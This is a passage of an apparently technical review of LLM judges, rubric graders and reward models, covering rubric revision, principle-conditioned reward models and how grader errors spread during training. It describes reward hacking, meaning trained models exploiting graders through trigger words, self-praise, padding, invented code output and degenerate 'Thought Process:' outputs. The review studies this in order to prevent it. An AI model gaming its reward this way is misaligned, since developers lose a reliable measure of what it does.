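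The choice of judge mattered more under a vague standard. When judges scored reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 passed, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. All three are recent Claude models, and weaker judges may not follow even a clear rubric. On CHARM-100, with the same settings, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels and Llama 3.1 8B only 19.4%. Lin found little difference between cheap and expensive judges given the same good rubric, but those were also recent models. Uyar's forceful prompt helped one small judge and made the other worse, so stricter instructions are not a dependable substitute for a better rubric.

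A test set with too few correct responses can hide an unreasonable rubric. One rubric that Opus wrote passed only 5.6% of correct reports and rejected 98.6% of flawed ones. It would be right 89% of the time on a set in which 90% of the reports were flawed, but only 52% of the time on a balanced set.

### When a model revises the rubric

Developers sometimes ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues had Opus do this for four rounds, starting from the hand-written checks. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Opus had added requirements that matched its own standard for a good report, especially that it include advice on repairs.

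This creates a substitution that no test of the judge would detect. The judge can follow every check exactly, but the checks now measure whether the response is good by the reviser's standard, which may differ from what the person who commissioned the rubric wanted.

To find out which checks cause errors, the researchers divide each failed report equally among the checks that failed it:

a check's share of a failed report = 1 / (number of checks that failed the report)

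A check gets credit for failing a flawed report and blame for failing a correct one. Each report is worth one point, split equally among the checks that fail it, so two checks that fail the same flawed report get half a point of credit each. If only one check catches a flawed report, deleting that check would let the report pass. Across 12 series of revisions, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 were the only check to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had failed a correct report.

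Labelled examples worked much better than self-review. Opus revised one of its own rubrics when given 36 reports marked pass or fail and the judge's answers. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 83.3%, and to 75% in the eight systems that had supplied no labels. Further self-review undid part of the improvement. For example, Opus deleted a check for any other real weakness in the system because it judged the check vague. The share of unexpected omissions caught with the rubric fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8.3% in another.

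Freezing the checks that came from people or labels, and testing every other change against labelled reports, largely prevented this and kept nine of ten series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality. The method preserves whatever standard the labels contain, so if the people who labelled the reports had answered a proxy question, it would preserve that question too.

Rubric edits that pass standard validation can still shift a judge's preferences and lower its accuracy in the target domain by up to 27.9%, according to *When Rubrics Backfire*.

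### Reward models that read a principle

Most reward models have to infer from preference labels what to reward. *RewardAnything* describes one that takes a written principle as input, such as "favour clear, concise language without jargon", along with a prompt and several responses. The model reasons about how well each response follows the principle, then scores and ranks them.

To make the training data, the researchers wrote 150 principles and had ten language models try to follow them. Four strong models scored the responses, and an algorithm kept the rankings that most of them agreed on. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the new model for matching these rankings. The penalty was larger for ranking a response that scored 2 above one that scored 5 than for swapping a 1 and a 2.

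RABench tests the result on 50 other principles. It has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs, and two people checked each ranking.

| Grader | Pairs ranked correctly on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, from which RewardAnything was built | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

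The principles helped, since removing them lowered accuracy by 14.5 points. But the version without principles still ranked two-thirds of the pairs correctly, so the response that follows the principle is often also the better one in general. RABench doesn't report separate results for pairs where it is the worse one. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four models that produced the rankings, which may have raised its score.

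Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from people's written comments on responses. If three annotators all said in some form that a piece of code was hard to read, the training example would pair that response with the principle "code readability" and the answer "no". The researchers removed "helpfulness" as a principle because it describes general quality. Their reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and its score is:

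score = log p(yes) − log p(no)

They also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. Three annotators had to agree on both responses. The principles cover accuracy, clarity, relevance, repetition and similar qualities. The next table compares the results with those on RM-Bench, whose Hard pairs give the wrong answer the more elaborate style.

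| Reward model | RM-Bench, Easy | RM-Bench, Hard | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on principles (Wang and colleagues) | 85.5% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on similar data without principles | 89.2% | 64.2% | 89.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 85.6% | 81.5% | 73.5% |

PrincipleBench barely separates following a principle from general quality, because the response that followed the principle was usually better overall. The Bradley-Terry model got 89.5% of the pairs right without being given the principle, only about ten pairs fewer than the model that was given it. RewardAnything's low score is partly due to a stricter rule. It compares responses with each other and had to be right in both orders, while the other two models score each response alone.

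The principles seem to matter much more on RM-Bench, where correctness and style can conflict. The Bradley-Terry model lost 25 points between Easy and Hard pairs, while the model trained on principles lost 5. Some of this improvement came from the form of the training, since a version that learned only whether responses were helpful scored 72.2% on Hard pairs, about halfway between the Bradley-Terry model's 64.2% and the 80.5% of the model trained on principles.

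A reward model could also do well on Hard pairs by always preferring the more correct response, whatever principle it was given. A stricter test would use the same pairs with a principle that favours elaborate formatting and check whether the model's preferences reversed.

### Training pairs that separate the relevant from the irrelevant

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) change the training pairs instead of adding a principle to the input. Their method, CROME, has a language model list the attributes that matter for a given prompt, then rewrite responses to improve or worsen one of these attributes.

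One prompt is a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The original response names greenhouse gases and changes in land use. A rewrite meant to improve accuracy adds that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more radiation. The training label marks the rewrite as better, so the reward model should learn to give a higher score for the added explanation.

The rewrite is also longer than the original, so this pair alone could teach the model to prefer length. A second rewrite of the same response is more concise than the original and is also preferred to it, so a model that simply preferred length would get that pair wrong.

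The neutral pairs deal with irrelevant differences. In one of these, two responses describe the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy. The original prompt asked about those themes, but the researchers replaced it with a question about how two standards for connecting electronic devices differ for a programmer. Neither response answers the new question, so the label is a tie. The loss for a tie is:

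loss = −½ × [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

Here the gap is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.127 when they differ by 2. A reward model that gives one description of the play a higher score under any prompt will have a higher loss on this pair. Training on neutral pairs directly reduces the prompt-free gap that Mao and colleagues measured. It also teaches the model that a well-written irrelevant response is no better than a badly written one, which some developers may not want.

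CROME raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. To test whether the model chose correct responses over longer ones, Srivastava and colleagues selected 1,105 pairs in which the right response was at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the wrong one. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 65.3% to 83.1%. Without the corresponding figures for pairs where the right response is longer, it is hard to tell how much of the gain reflects a new preference for short answers.

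The results on RewardBench 2 are more mixed. On Focus, where the wrong responses fail to address the prompt, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 73.9%, as the neutral pairs might lead us to expect. On Precise Instruction Following, where code checks requirements such as avoiding a letter, accuracy fell from 33.8% to 31.9%. That is a difference of about three prompts out of 160, so CROME had no detectable effect on whether the reward model enforced literal requirements. Training on pairs in which a good response breaks one such requirement and an otherwise similar response meets it might help more, because the reward model could not pick the winner by general quality.

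## Does substitution matter once verdicts are used as rewards?

If a grader only reports scores, an error on one response in fifty does little harm. Training on those scores can make the same error more common, because the model learns to write more of the useful-looking responses that fail the criterion but score well. Such responses are rare in the data developers use to validate a grader, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence about how the grader will handle the model's later outputs.

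### A selection example

In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model writes three kinds of response and the grader judges usefulness. The figures are invented.

| Response | Share | Correct score | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the criterion | 70% | 8 | 8 |
| Fails it and looks poor | 28% | 4 | 4 |
| Fails it but looks exceptionally useful | 2% | 4 | 10 |

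The grader scores 98% of these responses correctly. With n = 4, the chance that a sample contains at least one response of the last kind is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, and the grader always picks one when it is present. If the model then learns to reproduce the selected responses exactly, this kind makes up 7.8% of its outputs. In the next round, the chance of picking one is 1 − 0.922⁴, or 27.6%.

A different grader also gets 98% of scores right, but it gives a 10 to a random 2% of responses, whatever their quality.

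| Round of selection and training | Usefulness grader: average score | Usefulness grader: responses that fail the criterion | Random-error grader: responses that fail the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.9 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 27.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9.5 | 72.6% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 99.4% | under 0.1% |

The random 10s don't favour any kind of response, so the model can't learn to get them. The usefulness grader's errors all favour one kind of response, which comes to dominate after four rounds. The average score the grader gives rises throughout, and a developer who checked the responses after one round would see a large improvement.

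The result depends on the bad responses scoring higher than the good ones. If the grader had given both an 8, the share of useful-looking failures would have settled at about 2.8%. Real training copies the selected responses less exactly, so the share would change more slowly.

Selecting responses from an unchanged model may never reach the harmful stage. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges choose among 4 to 40 responses to medical and science questions. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the choices. The average gain over taking a single response rose from 7.8 points with 4 responses to 17.2 with 40. This is good evidence that selection helped, although one of the judges was GPT-OSS-20B, which may share errors with the grader, a larger model from the same family.

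### Random errors and errors with a trigger

For random errors, a simple formula predicts whether training will work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give it as:

J = 1 − (share of bad responses passed) − (share of good responses failed)

When each verdict is worth 0 or 1, J is the average reward for good responses minus the average reward for bad ones. A grader that passes 20% of bad responses and fails 10% of good ones has a J of 0.7. Learning is slower than with a perfect grader, but it goes in the right direction as long as J is above zero. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a model's maths accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

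The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the response is good. That assumption fails for the grader that judged only usefulness and matched 90 of 100 labels. When a useful response that fails the criterion competes with a useless one that meets it, this grader always rewards the wrong one. Yet its J is about 0.79, which suggests a good source of rewards, because it passed only 5 of the 40 bad responses and failed only 5 of the 60 good ones.

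Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums with long decimals, used a program to check the models' answers against the correct ones, and deliberately added errors to the program's verdicts.

| Error added to the program | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
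| Fails right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Passes answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Passes any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% with "python" and 64.3% with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct program. The effects differed because responses that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while the model included "python" by writing code it couldn't run and making up the output.

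Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. The training method samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (response's reward − group average) / (group's standard deviation)

The conditional advantage of a word is the average advantage, under correct rewards, of the responses that contain it. When a word was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage, rewarding it made accuracy collapse. Rewarding a word with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, because nearly every response soon earned full reward, leaving no differences in reward to learn from. Rare words with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm.

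The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the program accepted wrong answers only if they erred in one direction. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up less accurate. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the program rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

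When a grader judges usefulness instead of what it was asked to judge, the main danger is therefore that it wrongly passes useful responses. Wrongly failing useless responses should matter less, unless the grader fails nearly every good response to some kind of question.

### Rubric judges during training

Rubric judges make errors that nobody introduced deliberately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to these errors during training. Reward hacking means earning more reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure.

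They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses for comparison. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated:

exploitation rate = (weight of those that the whole panel rejected) / (weight of all newly met criteria)

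With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under GPT-4o-mini on medical questions.

A rising rate does not by itself show that the judge was making more errors. Once a model stops improving, it meets few new criteria, but the judge's random errors still produce wrong passes, which then make up more of the total. The rewards are better evidence, because GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near it.

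Some of the wrong passes look like substitution. In 21.1% of the wrong passes, the judge checked only whether the response was on the right broad topic. In another 32.9%, it accepted a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. But the mix of errors barely changed during training, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit one proxy question in particular. GPT-5.4 described the errors using the judges' explanations, which are not reliable evidence of what caused a verdict.

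A better judge did not remove every problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The rubric was a poor proxy for quality, so even a judge that applied every criterion literally would have rewarded these responses. Rewording a rubric could cause the same problem if it moves the rubric away from its author's standard.

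### Why cheap judges can still work

Plesner and colleagues found more reassuring results. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with different judges, then had three frontier models grade the results. On average, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 1 point lower when trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge than with the best judge in each comparison. They estimate that grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than with the frontier models.

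The next table shows some of the results on difficult HealthBench questions. F1 measures a judge's agreement with the frontier models. It combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the judge finds.

| Training judge | F1 | Score of the trained 8B model | Score of the trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
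| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1, but training with Gemma more than doubled the larger model's score, while training with Qwen halved it. Mistral 4 small agreed with the frontier models much less often than Qwen3 8B did, yet training with it worked far better. Plesner and colleagues could not establish why training with Qwen3 8B failed. The rate of agreement evidently misses something important, and the kind of error a judge makes is an obvious candidate.

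All the errors in this study came from the judges. They probably included both random and systematic errors, but Plesner and colleagues did not separate the two or test specifically for biases that a model could exploit. The finding that training is "robust to erroneous rewards" therefore applies to the mixture of errors these judges made. In an earlier experiment on coding tasks, they controlled the kind of error but used only random errors. Performance stayed within about a point of training with correct rewards when up to 20% of the rewards were flipped.

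The final grading could also miss some exploitation. The frontier models graded with rubrics, so if the rubrics didn't penalise the kind of long, inaccurate answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found, the models would reward them. On legal and financial questions, the average response grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra length was useful detail or padding. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which training against reasoning judges produced responses that also fooled the judge used for the final evaluation.

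The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can improve under a cheap judge and also exploit it in the same run. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain after its score peaked, but it still finished above its starting point.

### Better verdicts and better rewards

Zhang and colleagues asked whether better judgments produce better trained models. They measured three aspects of a judge's quality. For accuracy, they compared its verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. For consistency, they had another model check whether the judge's written critique supported its verdict. For stability, they repeated each call five times and tried stricter and more lenient instructions.

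They then trained two small models using judges that either answered true or false for each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 where GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Yet GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when it gave ratings in all four settings where the researchers measured its accuracy. Many of the differences between trained models were small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence that ratings work better for training is only suggestive.

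Ties are a likely explanation. If all eight responses to a question receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Ratings broke many of these ties. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore provide better rewards if it distinguishes more finely among the responses to each question.

Lower accuracy sometimes went with worse training results. Grading all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and training on the resulting grades produced the better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those early in the list.

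None of the three measures would detect substitution, because a judge that rated only usefulness could do well on all of them. Zhang and colleagues took their test responses from training runs, which is better than testing only on the original model's outputs, but they did not separate the responses where usefulness and the criterion conflict.

### When one bias replaces another

When a reward favours long responses, developers often subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that the penalty can strengthen a different bias. "Substitution" in their title means one bias replacing another, not a grader answering a proxy question. The two kinds of substitution can be connected, since a reward model that stops favouring length may start favouring confident tone instead of correctness.

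They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using the score from a Skywork reward model, with a penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each version four times.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
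| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became overconfident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty probably caused both problems.

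Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler possible explanation is that caveats and intermediate steps take up tokens, so a model might drop them to avoid the penalty even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. Measuring how much the reward model favours confident responses over less confident ones of the same length would help separate these explanations.

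Lamparth and colleagues also show why the usual checks miss such failures. Developers test a correction on a fixed set of responses, but the trained model writes different ones. They prove that corrections with identical results on the fixed set can have opposite effects after training, depending on the starting model. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

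A published correction for length reduced the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. When one corrected reward model was used to select answers to school maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

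### Which errors a model learns to exploit

Random errors mostly average out, though they slow training and can lower the final result when training time is limited. Systematic errors are more dangerous, but only if the model can produce the responses that trigger them and earns more reward by doing so. Gupta and Joshi describe coding tests that passed some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate tests changed by only 0.20, and the errors didn't spread during training. In another case, a judge tended to pass anything that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from the model being trained became the words "Thought Process:".

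Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how soon a model learns to exploit such a weakness. They added 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Rewarding self-praise lowered performance most on HealthBench, where the model scored 36.1 after training, compared with 47.4 when trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

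The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if the feature was already more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, which corresponds to an odds ratio above 1. Features with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 took more than 450 steps to exploit, while those with ratios of 1.02 and 1.09 took 68 and 116. This pattern is based on only six runs.

Usefulness and meeting the criterion usually go together, so a model whose grader rewards usefulness should learn early to give useful responses. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that the model's performance on the criterion would then level off instead of collapsing, because useful responses are more likely than useless ones to meet it. Such a plateau would be easy to overlook, since the model would still have improved. This prediction draws on experiments with keywords, arithmetic and added bonuses, none of which used a grader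 known to substitute usefulness for a criterion.

Some remedies may work only against narrower exploits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. This should help when a model has learned to satisfy particular criteria with stock phrases. It would help less with a grader that passes every criterion when a response seems useful, because that response would score well on whichever criteria remained.
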